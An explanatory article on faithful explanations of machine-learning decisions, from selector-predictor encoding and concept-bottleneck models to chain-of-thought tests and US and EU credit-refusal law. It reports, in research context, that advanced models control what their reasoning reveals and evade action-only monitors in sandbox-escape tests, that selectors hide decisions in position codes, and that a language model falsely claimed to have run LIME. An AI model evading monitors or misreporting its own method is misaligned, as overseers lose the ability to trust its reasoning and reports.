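Suppose a selector can pass only one word of each film review to a predictor. During training, the selector develops a code in which it keeps the first word of reviews it classifies as positive and the last word of those it classifies as negative. For "This film is a delight", it keeps "This". The predictor receives "This" and four blanks, and outputs "positive" because it has learned to do so whenever the visible word comes first.

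The explanation took part in the decision, because showing "delight" instead of "This" would change the answer to "negative". But the word itself is irrelevant, since putting "Awful" in the same position would leave the answer positive. The selector made the decision using words that the reader never sees, and conveyed it through the position of the word it showed.

Removing the blanks would not solve the problem. The selector could keep "the" for positive reviews and "a" for negative ones, since most reviews contain both.

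*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports a code of this kind in a real system. L2X, which trains the selector and predictor together, was 96.0% accurate on handwritten digits when the selector passed the predictor only one pixel per image. The pixel's value, dark or light, reveals very little about the digit, but its position among the 784 pixels can carry up to log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits of information, and naming one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

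To expose such codes, Jethani and colleagues built a separate evaluator called EVAL-X. They hid each pixel in its training images with a probability of one half, so it learned to predict from whichever pixels were visible without learning any pattern in how a selector chooses them. They also built a select-then-predict system, REAL-X, whose predictor learns from random selections in the same way. INVASE is another earlier method that trains the selector and predictor together.

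| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, whole image | 97.8% | – |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to chance. ROAR would not have detected the problem, because it trains new networks on the altered images, and those networks can learn the code just as the original predictor did.

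The table also shows that REAL-X was four percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network. This gap is partly the result of the researchers' decision to look for the smallest selection that kept accuracy within 5% of the full model. A larger selection might have been more accurate, but it would have been a less concise explanation.

On chest X-rays, half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X was 75.0% accurate with its own predictor, compared with 78.0% for a network that used the whole image. EVAL-X reached only 54.0% on the regions L2X had selected. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they contained enough information to make the diagnosis, and REAL-X came first nearly every time. This is good evidence that doctors could use REAL-X's selections, but the radiologists could not see what the network had used.

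### The fact that decides which facts count

A selector can also leave out a feature that affected the decision without using any obvious code. Suppose a lender judges homeowners by the value of their property and everyone else by their income. For a tenant, the selector shows the predictor only "income: 0.2". This choice indicates that the applicant does not own a home, so the predictor can apply the right rule and refuse the loan. The explanation leaves out housing status, even though a homeowner with the same income might have been approved.

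Jethani and colleagues proved that joint training favours this kind of omission when the selector must also select few features. In their medical example, an abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, might make heart scans the best guide to a patient's risk, while a normal level makes a chest X-ray more useful. An explanation could then include the scan but omit the troponin result that made it relevant. In artificial data with one feature that determined which others were relevant, REAL-X selected that feature every time, while L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%.

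Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, give a definition that covers both problems. A selection encodes information if knowing that the selector chose it helps to predict the label, even for someone who already knows the selected values. Without encoding,

P(y | x_S, the selector chose S) = P(y | x_S)

where y is the label. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, the word "This" says nothing about the verdict, and the selector judges 95% of each kind correctly. The right side is then 50% and the left side is 95%. The equation fails for the tenant too, because the choice of income reveals the housing status.

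Checking the equation in practice is harder because both probabilities have to be estimated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that EVAL-X can be fooled. In a test on film reviews, each explanation consisted of ten words statistically typical of the label the classifier had predicted, and the words were chosen using nothing else from the classifier. The evaluator got the label right from these words 83.7% of the time, which was high enough for them to avoid detection as a code.

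These explanations would also look convincing. If a classifier relied on "9/10" at the end of a review, a list containing "superb" and "moving" could pass the test and satisfy the reader while omitting the text the classifier used. A narrator given the list could not detect the omission.

### Route the decision through named concepts

Words and pixels are often poor units for an explanation. Koh and colleagues (2020) proposed the concept bottleneck model, which first converts the input into concepts that people have named and then computes the output from those concepts alone:

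x → c → y

For a loan, c might contain "stable employment" and "manageable debt". Developers need training cases labelled with both the concepts and the outcome. If the second step is a weighted sum, the model can print each concept's contribution, as an additive model does for each feature.

The contributions are exact, but a concept may include information that its name doesn't suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose an applicant's work history justifies a value of 0.5 for stable employment. During training, the network learned to add 0.2 to this value for people from prosperous postcodes because doing so improved its predictions. The applicant lives in one, so the concept's value is 0.7. With a weight of 0.6, it contributes 0.42, and the letter correctly reports that figure for "stable employment", although 0.12 of it comes from the postcode.

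To find this, a tester has to change the postcode, keep the work history the same, and see whether the value for stable employment changes. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal it.

Leakage arises because the two steps are trained together, so the first learns to pass along any information that helps the second. Koh and colleagues' remedy, as Madsen and colleagues describe it in their 2026 paper, is to train the steps separately, using the human labels instead of the first step's estimates as input to the second. The second step then learns how much weight to give stable employment from values that contain no trace of the postcode. The network also loses whatever accuracy the leak provided, and if the list of concepts lacks something important, the second step has no other way to get it.

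### A language model with a concept layer

Madsen and colleagues applied the idea on a much larger scale in August 2026. Their model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters. They used other language models to annotate more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 named concepts, from broad themes such as sport to specific programming techniques. Just before the output, Steerling splits its internal state into three parts, so the score of every possible next word is an exact sum:

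score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The unnamed concepts, about three times as numerous, pick up what the named ones miss. The remainder holds whatever is left.

The paper sets five conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable with respect to a given kind of explanation:

- The quantities in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- The explanation correctly predicts, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes those quantities.
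- The model's training included the kinds of altered input or internal state used to check this.
- The human label for each quantity accurately describes what it contains.
- The quantities account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest.

SHAP scores for an ordinary classifier fail the first condition, however accurate they are. Steerling's concept contributions meet it, but its other two kinds of explanation do not come from the forward computation. Steerling scores the words of the prompt with integrated gradients, and it finds related training texts by a similarity search, which the researchers do not present as causal.

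Steerling's training improves its integrated gradients. The model was trained to fill in masked words, so the mask already represents a missing word and is a better baseline than an arbitrary blank. Madsen and colleagues go further and describe the whole path from mask to word as one the model was trained on. That seems too strong, because training included masks and words but not the blends between them.

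The concept sum has its own limits. Named and unnamed concepts together made up 89.3% of the total absolute contribution in the final version. That figure does not separate the two, so the share a person could read may be much smaller. Deleting the remainder would have raised the figure to 100%, but in the researchers' trials this made the model noticeably less capable. The sum also begins late in the computation, so it can show that the concept "state elections" raised a word's score, but not why billions of earlier operations made that concept active.

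Leakage is a concern here too. For part of the training, the researchers gave Steerling the annotated concepts instead of its own estimates, to make it less likely to encode extra information in those estimates. They also penalised overlap between the named and unnamed parts, but a measure of that overlap still rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when they trained the model to follow instructions. When two parts carry the same information, the credit each receives partly reflects how training happened to divide it.

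The strongest evidence that the concepts affect Steerling's output comes from changing them. Before Steerling's later training stages, its ordinary output scored 0.03 out of 2 for the presence of a randomly chosen concept. Pushing the model's internal state towards that concept raised the score to 1.07, compared with 0.91 for asking for the concept in the prompt. The push also made the text less fluent, and some rarer concepts never became active however strong it was. Training Steerling to respond to such changes raised the score to 1.25.

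The accuracy cost is harder to establish. The table compares average scores on standard tests with those of open models of similar size:

| Version | Steerling-8B | Range of other models | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 51.6% | 48.2% to 67.3% | 57.8% |
| After instruction training | 33.6% | 27.9% to 55.4% | 45.4% |

Steerling is about 10% below the other models in the first row, which the paper emphasises, and about 25% below them in the second. Neither gap measures how much interpretability alone reduces performance, because the other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and Steerling's original training data contained little mathematics or code.

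The fairer comparison is between smaller models trained with and without the concept layer. From these, Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. For both types of language model in the comparison, the fitted curves predict that the version with the concept layer will eventually have the lower error. This trend is encouraging but uncertain, because the margins of uncertainty overlap. The concept layer also held 89% of all parameters in the smallest model, which put the concept models at a disadvantage at that size and made them appear to catch up faster. At eight billion parameters, where the layer holds only 4%, the researchers did not train a matching model without it.

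A bank's task is much easier because it needs only a few dozen concepts instead of 33,000. It can also spend an afternoon training an otherwise identical model without the concepts, to measure directly how much they reduce performance.

### Reasoning written before the answer

A bank can also use a language model as the classifier, by putting the application in a prompt and asking for a decision. Such a model can write out its reasoning first. If M is the language model,

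reasoning = M(x)
answer = M(x, reasoning)

Unlike scores computed afterwards, the reasoning is an input to the answer, so it can influence the decision. But x is also an input, and the model may base its answer on x alone.

Suppose the model writes "The applicant's debt is very high, at 0.9" and then refuses the loan. To find out whether that sentence mattered, a tester can change it to "The applicant's debt is low, at 0.1" and let the model continue. If the model now approves the loan, its answer depends on the sentence. If it still refuses, the sentence may have been irrelevant, or the model may have used the debt figure in the application, which is still 0.9. This is the OR problem again, because the fact has two sources and the tester changed only one. The tester should also try removing the debt from the application and leaving it in the reasoning.

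*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) reviews several tests of this type, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes, reword it or replace it with dots. In one illustration, a model has to work out 3!, and the tester changes its reasoning to end in 8. If the model still answers 6, its answer did not depend on the changed text. If a paraphrase changes the answer, the exact wording was carrying information, much like the position of a selected word.

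Other tests look for causes that the reasoning omits. The tester adds a hint to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is A". If the hint changes the answer and the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out something that affected the result. A tester could vary a loan applicant's name in the same way.

Parcalabescu and Frank object that these tests do not measure faithfulness. The tests compare only outputs, so they can show whether a model is consistent with itself but not whether its explanation matches its internal process. When they ran the tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, the results differed widely from test to test. Their objection is right about claims such as "this is how the model reasoned". It has less force against the narrower claim that the answer depended on a particular sentence, because editing the sentence and rerunning the model tests that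 claim directly, though the result applies only to the edit tried.

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, compared language models' answers with and without written reasoning. The models received contested yes/no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, together with web documents on both sides. Writing out reasoning before answering changed the probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point on average. Naphade infers that the reasoning mostly rationalised answers the models would have given anyway. That may be true, but the study averages signed changes, so a 20-point rise on half of the questions and a 20-point fall on the rest would average to zero. The size of the change on each question would be better evidence, and testing whether edits to the reasoning change the answer would be better still.

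Results for one model may not hold for its successors. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models can solve a growing number of hard problems with no visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. A loan decision is easy by comparison, so a current model can probably reach one without writing out any reasoning, and any reasoning it does write may have little effect on the decision.

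The institute still sees value in visible reasoning. When it told models to break out of weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions, and it found no other method that can yet fully replace reading the reasoning. The reasoning is also worth keeping for a bank, as a source of possible reasons for a refusal. In Hong and Roth's prediction test, it was the most useful kind of explanation, though mostly because of the information it contained about the passage. Before a bank tells an applicant that the reasoning explains the refusal, it should edit the relevant sentence and rerun the model.

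### Importance that the model reports itself

Many users ask a language model for its answer and then for the features that mattered most. The order is now reversed:

answer = M(x)
report = M(x, answer)

A report written after the answer cannot have influenced it, even if both appear in one response, because a language model writes from left to right. Like a SHAP score, the report is post-hoc, but no defined calculation produces it. It could still be accurate, so researchers have compared such reports with measured importance.

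AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, used four small open models to predict company bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial licences. They computed SHAP scores for 250 cases per task and worked out whether a higher value of each feature tended to raise the prediction, lower it or do neither. Then they asked the models which of the three applied to each feature. Guessing would match SHAP on 33% of features. Averaged over the tasks, the models matched it on 25% to 50%, or 29% to 57% when they also had to give a reason.

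In one case, Qwen 2.5 reported that a feature made bankruptcy more likely, although high values of that feature strongly lowered its own predictions of bankruptcy. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models judged features by their names, since words like "profit" and "liabilities" suggest whether bankruptcy is more or less likely. They recommend replacing the names with neutral labels.

This is weaker evidence about self-knowledge than it first appears, because the researchers asked about each feature in a separate prompt that contained no company or applicant, and they asked about its effect on the task, not on the model's own predictions. A model could correctly answer that debt makes bankruptcy more likely and still treat debt as making it less likely when predicting. These models did predict badly, scoring between 0.53 and 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The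 study does show that a language model's general account of a task is a poor guide to how that model performs it.

In a more direct test, Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B to name, for 200 of the contested questions, the document whose removal would change its decision most. Naphade then removed each document in turn and measured the change. The model named the right document 26% of the time. With about nine documents per question, guessing would succeed about 11% of the time, so its answers contained some information but were usually wrong.

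The task may have been harder than it sounds. Across the full set of questions, supplying all the documents together changed only 12% of this model's yes/no answers, so on many questions the most influential document may have mattered barely more than the next one. Removing a document can also have little effect when others make the same point. Counting how often the model named one of the three most influential documents would have shown whether its errors were near misses.

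The most extensive comparison concerns entity matching, the task of deciding whether two records, such as product listings from different shops, describe the same thing. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. In a single response, each model gave its answer, an importance score for every field, and a change to the records that would reverse the answer. The researchers compared these scores and changes with the results of post-hoc explainers that rerun the model on altered records.

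The test removed the top-ranked fields in stages and measured how well the model still matched the records. A good ranking makes performance collapse early, so a lower result is better. The post-hoc explainers did better, with results below 0.1, compared with 0.15 to 0.32 for the models' own scores. The explainers have some advantage here because they also work by altering records, just as leave-one-out has an advantage in a removal test.

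The proposed changes are easier to judge, because each one can be tested to see whether it reverses the answer. When Teofili and colleagues made the changes and reran the models, 63% to 81% of the models' own proposals worked, compared with 82% to 100% of the explainers'. One explainer succeeded every time because it alters a record until the answer changes, so it proposes only changes it has already tested. An applicant could rely less on a language model's advice about how to get approved, because the model has not tested it.

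The reported rankings also changed with the style of the prompt. For Claude and Llama, rankings of the same fields under two different prompts often had a correlation between 0 and 0.5, and for ChatGPT-5 it was around 0.6. Some of this change could reflect a real difference in the model's computation, because a different prompt is a different input. But a bank that changed its prompt template could send different reasons for the same decision.

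Teofili and colleagues then asked each model how it had calculated its scores. ChatGPT-5 usually replied that it had run LIME and gave the correct formula, but LIME needs many runs on altered records, and the model had produced its scores in a single response. In several other replies, it described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb similar to LIME and stated that it had not run the full method. Llama's description of its procedure changed from one record to the next. A plausible account of a method is therefore not evidence that the model used it, so a narrator that receives self-reported scores should not present them as LIME or SHAP results.

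Self-reports can still save work. ELLMER, a hybrid method from Teofili and colleagues, collects the fields a model names under three different prompts and runs a post-hoc explainer on the most frequently named ones. Its explanations were about as reliable as the full explainer's, and it used a tenth to a hundredth of the tokens. A lender could similarly ask its language model which features mattered and change only those. But the model might not report a feature that affected its decision, such as the applicant's name, so the lender should also vary a few unreported features.

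## Decide what a written explanation may claim

A lender that has tested its scores and its letters still has to decide what the letters can say. "Your debt counted against you" and "with less debt we would have approved you" sound similar but need different evidence, and the lender may have evidence for only one of them.

### Match each claim to its evidence

Most sentences about a classifier make one of four claims. For the applicant of the linear formula, they could read:

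| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "The program received a figure for your debt." | The list of inputs and the record of this case |
| Contribution | "Compared with average applicants, your debt lowered the result by 0.20." | Tested scores, with the method and the reference |
| Change | "With debt of 0.6 and nothing else different, we would have approved you." | A rerun with exactly that change |
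| Procedure | "The program multiplied your debt by 0.4 and subtracted the answer." | The code, or a recording of the program's internal steps |

The table lists claims from least to most informative about the classifier, but the work needed to support them doesn't increase in the same order. A change claim can take a single run of the classifier, while a contribution claim takes an explainer and all the checks on it.

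Evidence for one claim also doesn't establish another. A program can receive an applicant's age and multiply it by zero, so "received" is a safer word than "used" until somebody has shown that changing the age changes the output. In the OR version of the fraud classifier, each warning sign scored 0.5, but neither was necessary.

The word "because" can be read as either claim. "We held your payment because it came from a new device" is defensible as a contribution claim, but most customers will read it as a change claim and try again from their old phone. If the bank has only the scores, it should write "contributed to" and name the comparison. If it has rerun the classifier, it can truthfully write that the payment would have gone through if neither sign had been present, which is more useful.

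Claims about the procedure a classifier followed are seldom worth making to an applicant. Importance scores and reruns can't support them, because two programs with identical outputs can add up different terms. The exception is an additive model that prints the terms it adds.

Some sentences in narrations make none of these claims. The remark that a low balance "signals limited financial cushion" needs evidence about borrowers, and "You will be approved next time" depends on a future model and credit policy. No test of the present classifier can establish either, so a narrator should leave them out unless someone supplies separate evidence.

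### Rewrite a refusal sentence by sentence

Suppose a narrator receives the correct scores for the refused applicant against average applicants, which are −0.20 for income, 0 for time in the job and −0.20 for debt. It writes:

> We refused your application because our system was concerned about your income and debt. It gave these two factors equal weight. High debt suggests that you may struggle with new repayments. Your time in your current job played no part in the decision. If you reduce your debt, we will be able to approve you.

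Every sentence in this paragraph goes beyond the evidence, and two are false. The paragraph would still pass an extraction check, because its directions and ranking match the table.

"Our system was concerned" describes a state of mind that a formula doesn't have. The lender knows that the formula's result was −0.11 and that applications with a result below 0 are refused, so the letter should open with those two facts. It should also list the three figures that went into the formula, because the applicant is the person most likely to notice a wrong one.

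"Equal weight" is false because the formula's weights are 0.5 for income and −0.4 for debt. The two contributions are equal, but only when the comparison is with average applicants, so the corrected explanation has to name that group.

The sentence about struggling with repayments should go, because it is another claim about borrowers.

The most damaging mistake is to write "Your time in your current job played no part", which misreads a score of 0 as "irrelevant". The formula added 0.15 for time in the job, and the score is 0 only because this applicant's figure, 0.5, is the average. With a figure of 0.9, the result would have been 0.10 + 0.27 − 0.36 = 0.01 and the lender would have approved the loan, which an applicant about to change jobs would want to know.

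The closing promise fails because cutting debt from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the result only to −0.07, which is still a refusal. By solving the formula, the lender can find the value of each figure that would have brought approval if the other two had stayed the same: income of at least 0.42, debt of at most 0.625, or time in the job of at least about 0.867. These thresholds apply to this application under this formula, so the sentence should say that meeting one of them would have brought approval.

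> Your application scored −0.11 on our formula, and we refuse applications that score below 0. The formula used three figures from our records: 0.2 for your income, 0.5 for your time in your current job and 0.9 for your existing debt. Compared with our average applicant, your lower income and higher debt each reduced your score by 0.20. With the other two figures unchanged, we would have approved this application if your income had been 0.42 or more, your debt 0.62 or less, or your time in the job 0.87 or more. If any of these figures is wrong, please tell us and we will run the formula again.

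A real letter would give the figures in euros and years. If the classifier were a forest, the lender could report only the values it had tried, and the sentence about contributions would have to name SHAP.

A language model can still help with the wording, but the lender should run the checks first and put the claims they support in the prompt. A model given only the score table has to infer which claims the scores support, and the paragraph above went wrong at that step.

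### Reasons for refusal under US law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons "must relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which makes them input claims. The lender must also identify the principal reasons, and the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

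The commentary requires less explanation than most narrators produce. A lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The lender therefore took an unnecessary legal risk by including the sentence about struggling with repayments.

In other respects the commentary is strict. When a scoring system produced the refusal, every reason the lender gives must be a factor that the system scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender must disclose the actual reason even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear, and the commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car. Narrators that reverse odd-looking scores to match common sense misstate the actual reason. A SHAP calculation that uses conditional averages would also misstate it if it gave a large score to a feature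 the classifier ignores.

Lenders may choose reasons in various ways, and the commentary describes two. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One method uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark.

In the lender's formula, the refused applicant's terms are +0.10, +0.15 and −0.36, and the average applicant's are +0.30, +0.15 and −0.16. Subtracting the average applicant's terms from the refused applicant's gives −0.20, 0 and −0.20, which are the SHAP scores. So for an additive model, SHAP computed against all applicants is the same as one of the two accepted methods.

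Comparing the refused applicant only with applicants who barely passed, rather than with all approved applicants, can change the order of the reasons. Suppose those who barely passed average 0.3 for income, 0.5 for time in the job and 0.7 for debt, which gives a result of 0.02. The refused applicant's differences are then −0.05, 0 and −0.08, so debt comes first instead of income. The letter would name the same two reasons either way, but if the lender's template had room for only one "main reason", the choice of reference group would determine which reason appeared.

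A forest doesn't assign points to each factor, so neither method applies to it as written. The commentary also accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar", but with a forest there is no official result to compare against. Computing SHAP values with one of the two groups as the baseline is a natural extension of the rule, and a lender could reasonably defend it, though the text doesn't settle whether it is acceptable.

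The reasons a lender must give also depend on how the application was refused. If a loan officer turns down an application that passed the scoring stage, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the scoring system considered the same factors. If the application fell into a grey band and the officer then refused it, the reasons must come from both stages, and SHAP scores can't supply the officer's reasons. If a bankruptcy or another single fact triggered an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact, and readers could easily miss it in a list of importance scores.

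### The 2022 circular and its withdrawal

In May 2022, the CFPB stated in Circular 2022-03 (Federal Register, 2022) that lenders must still give specific reasons when complex algorithms make those reasons hard to identify. A lender's failure to understand its own methods was no defense, and a lender could not use a model that left it unable to give accurate reasons.

A footnote described post-hoc explanations as approximations of models and said that "creditors must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations", which it warned might be impossible with less interpretable models. That description doesn't fit every post-hoc method, since exact SHAP scores for a tree model are not approximations. The requirement is still sound, because exact scores can use the wrong reference or have the wrong sign, and the lender has to be able to detect such errors.

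The circular also repeated a warning from Regulation B's sample forms, which include a checklist of common reasons. Ticking the closest item is not enough if the lender used a different factor. A language-model narrator makes a similar mistake when it turns "balance of the checking account" into "your overall finances", which is related to the original factor but not the same.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. It was one of 67 documents the bureau withdrew that day, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

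By its own terms, the circular was a policy statement that imposed no legal requirements on lenders, so its withdrawal removed none. It drew its conclusions from the Act, the regulation and the commentary, and the commentary still requires accurate reasons. Lenders no longer have an official statement that this requirement extends to checking the explainer.

In April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule changing Regulation B, but the changes don't concern the reasons a lender must give. The rule, effective from July 21, covers disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programs. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* says the rule ends the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its results. NCLC condemned the rule in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation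 B*.

### The EU's right to an explanation

In the leading European case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The customer, whom the judgment calls CK, asked how the assessment worked. Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also supplied a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

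The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, February 27, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Its main purpose is to let them contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

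The court ruled out both a complex formula and a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible, even though those words sound like a demand for a procedure claim. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the decision used. For profiling like CK's, the court added that the Austrian judges could find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

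That is a change claim, so the evidence for it has to come from rerunning the classifier. The judgment doesn't mention anything like a Shapley score, and such a score doesn't answer the question the court suggested. The rewritten refusal answers it in the sentence about the figures that would have led to approval. Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" was much closer to the narrator's first draft, and the court required the company to explain how the actual assessment had reached its result.

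An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to disclose far more, including at least the data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores obtained under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's own score, so that CK could verify this information. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list as a general standard. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. National law may not rule out disclosure in advance.

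Article 86 of the AI Act extends the right to an explanation to decisions in which a person takes part. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, an organisation that uses a high-risk system and bases a decision on its output must provide the explanation. The explanation must cover the system's role, so a bank whose officer signs each refusal would have to explain what the officer did with the score. The article applies only where no other EU law already provides the right.

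Most of the Act became applicable on August 2, 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*), and this appears to include Article 86. A week earlier, the EU had published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in its Official Journal, postponing the main rules for high-risk systems. The new date for credit scoring is December 2, 2027 (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). However, the postponement covers three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

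But the same regulation exempts the operators of a high-risk system from the Act if the system was on the market or in service before the postponed rules begin to apply in December 2027. Every credit model in use today meets that condition. The exemption ends if the system's design changes significantly from that date. Read literally, the provision would leave applicants with a right they can't yet use against any private lender. A court might read it more narrowly, so a lender would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

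Consumer lenders have an earlier deadline. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, has applied through each country's national law since November 20, 2026. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18 lets the consumer request human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer may also express a view and ask for a review. Unlike the GDPR right, this right applies even when the decision isn't fully automated, so Article 86 of the AI Act may add little for ordinary consumer loans.

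### Whether importance scores are enough

The first argument for importance scores is that they suit a duty to explain a single decision after it is made. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) rated explanation methods on the properties each provision of the Act calls for. SHAP had the highest faithfulness rating for Article 86, at 0.80. The paper describes both SHAP and LIME as strongly faithful under clear axioms, and SHAP as more reliable but slower.

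This is a reason to choose SHAP over weaker explainers, but it is weak evidence about any particular letter, because the ratings apply to the method. A lender that uses a top-rated method with an unsuitable reference will still mislead people. The axioms also don't establish what would have changed the decision.

Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, are more sceptical. They derived requirements from several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability, and found that each area needs explanations with different properties. In their view, existing methods don't fully meet these needs, especially for correctness and estimates of confidence in an explanation. In 2026, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber published a systematic review of what they call the "law-XAI translation gap" (XAI is short for explainable AI).

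*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends SHAP to auditors and to people who rule on disputes, but lists its limits as "correlation not cause", openness to manipulation and heavy computation for models other than trees. The point about correlation is right if the question is what causes borrowers' outcomes, but it is too harsh on SHAP with marginal averages, which measures how the inputs affect the model's output. The book's point about manipulation is more persuasive. If somebody can rig an explainer to make a model look fair, its explanations can't prove that the model is fair.

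The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) wants explanations to do still more. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the court's reading of "meaningful" also applies to Article 86. On that view, an explanation should help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight, and companies should send one without waiting for a request. Importance scores contain no information about oversight, so if regulators adopt BEUC's position, a letter built from a score table will not be enough, however accurate it is.

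Tested scores are probably good enough for choosing which factors to name in a US refusal, provided the reference matches one of the two groups in the commentary. They are a weak basis for a European explanation on their own, because the judgment points towards explaining what changes in the data would do, and the scores don't show that. A lender can find this out with a few extra runs, which cost almost nothing.

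### Keep a record that an auditor can rerun

A lender may have to defend a letter years later, when it has retrained the classifier and the language model's supplier has retired the version that wrote the text. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes standard documentation for explanations. For a narrated refusal, the file should hold at least the following:

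| Record | Contents for the refused applicant | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer | SHAP with marginal averages, and the software version | Whether an unused feature could have received a score |
| Reference | The group, its date and its averages (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) | Whether the letter names the right comparison |
| Settings | Output scale, random seed and number of samples | Whether a second run gives the same scores |
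| Score table | All three scores and the base value of 0.29 | Whether they add up to −0.11, and what the letter left out |
| Prompt | The full text, including instructions | Whether an error was in the prompt or came from the narrator |
| Narrator version | The exact model, its sampling settings and every draft | Which other letters may share a fault |
| Test results | Each rerun with its inputs and output, and each failed check | Which evidence supports each sentence |

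None of this is useful without the classifier, so the lender also needs to keep the version that made the decision, the applicant's data at the time, the output and the threshold. If a human officer took part, the file should include what the officer saw and wrote.

The reference is the easiest item to lose, because many systems recalculate their averages as new applications arrive. If average income rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the refused applicant's score for income becomes −0.25 under the same formula, and an auditor who reruns the explainer will conclude that the letter was wrong. Storing the averages is enough for a linear model, but for a forest the lender must keep the reference cases themselves, because SHAP runs the classifier on them. Those cases contain other people's data, so they belong in the file for the regulator or the court, not in the letter.

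The narrator's step is the only one an auditor may be unable to repeat, since a language model can write different text from the same prompt. The lender should keep the letter exactly as sent and link each sentence to the item that supports it. In the rewritten refusal, the sentence about the average applicant would be linked to the score table and the reference, and the sentence about approval to three calculations. The lender should remove any unsupported sentence before sending the letter.
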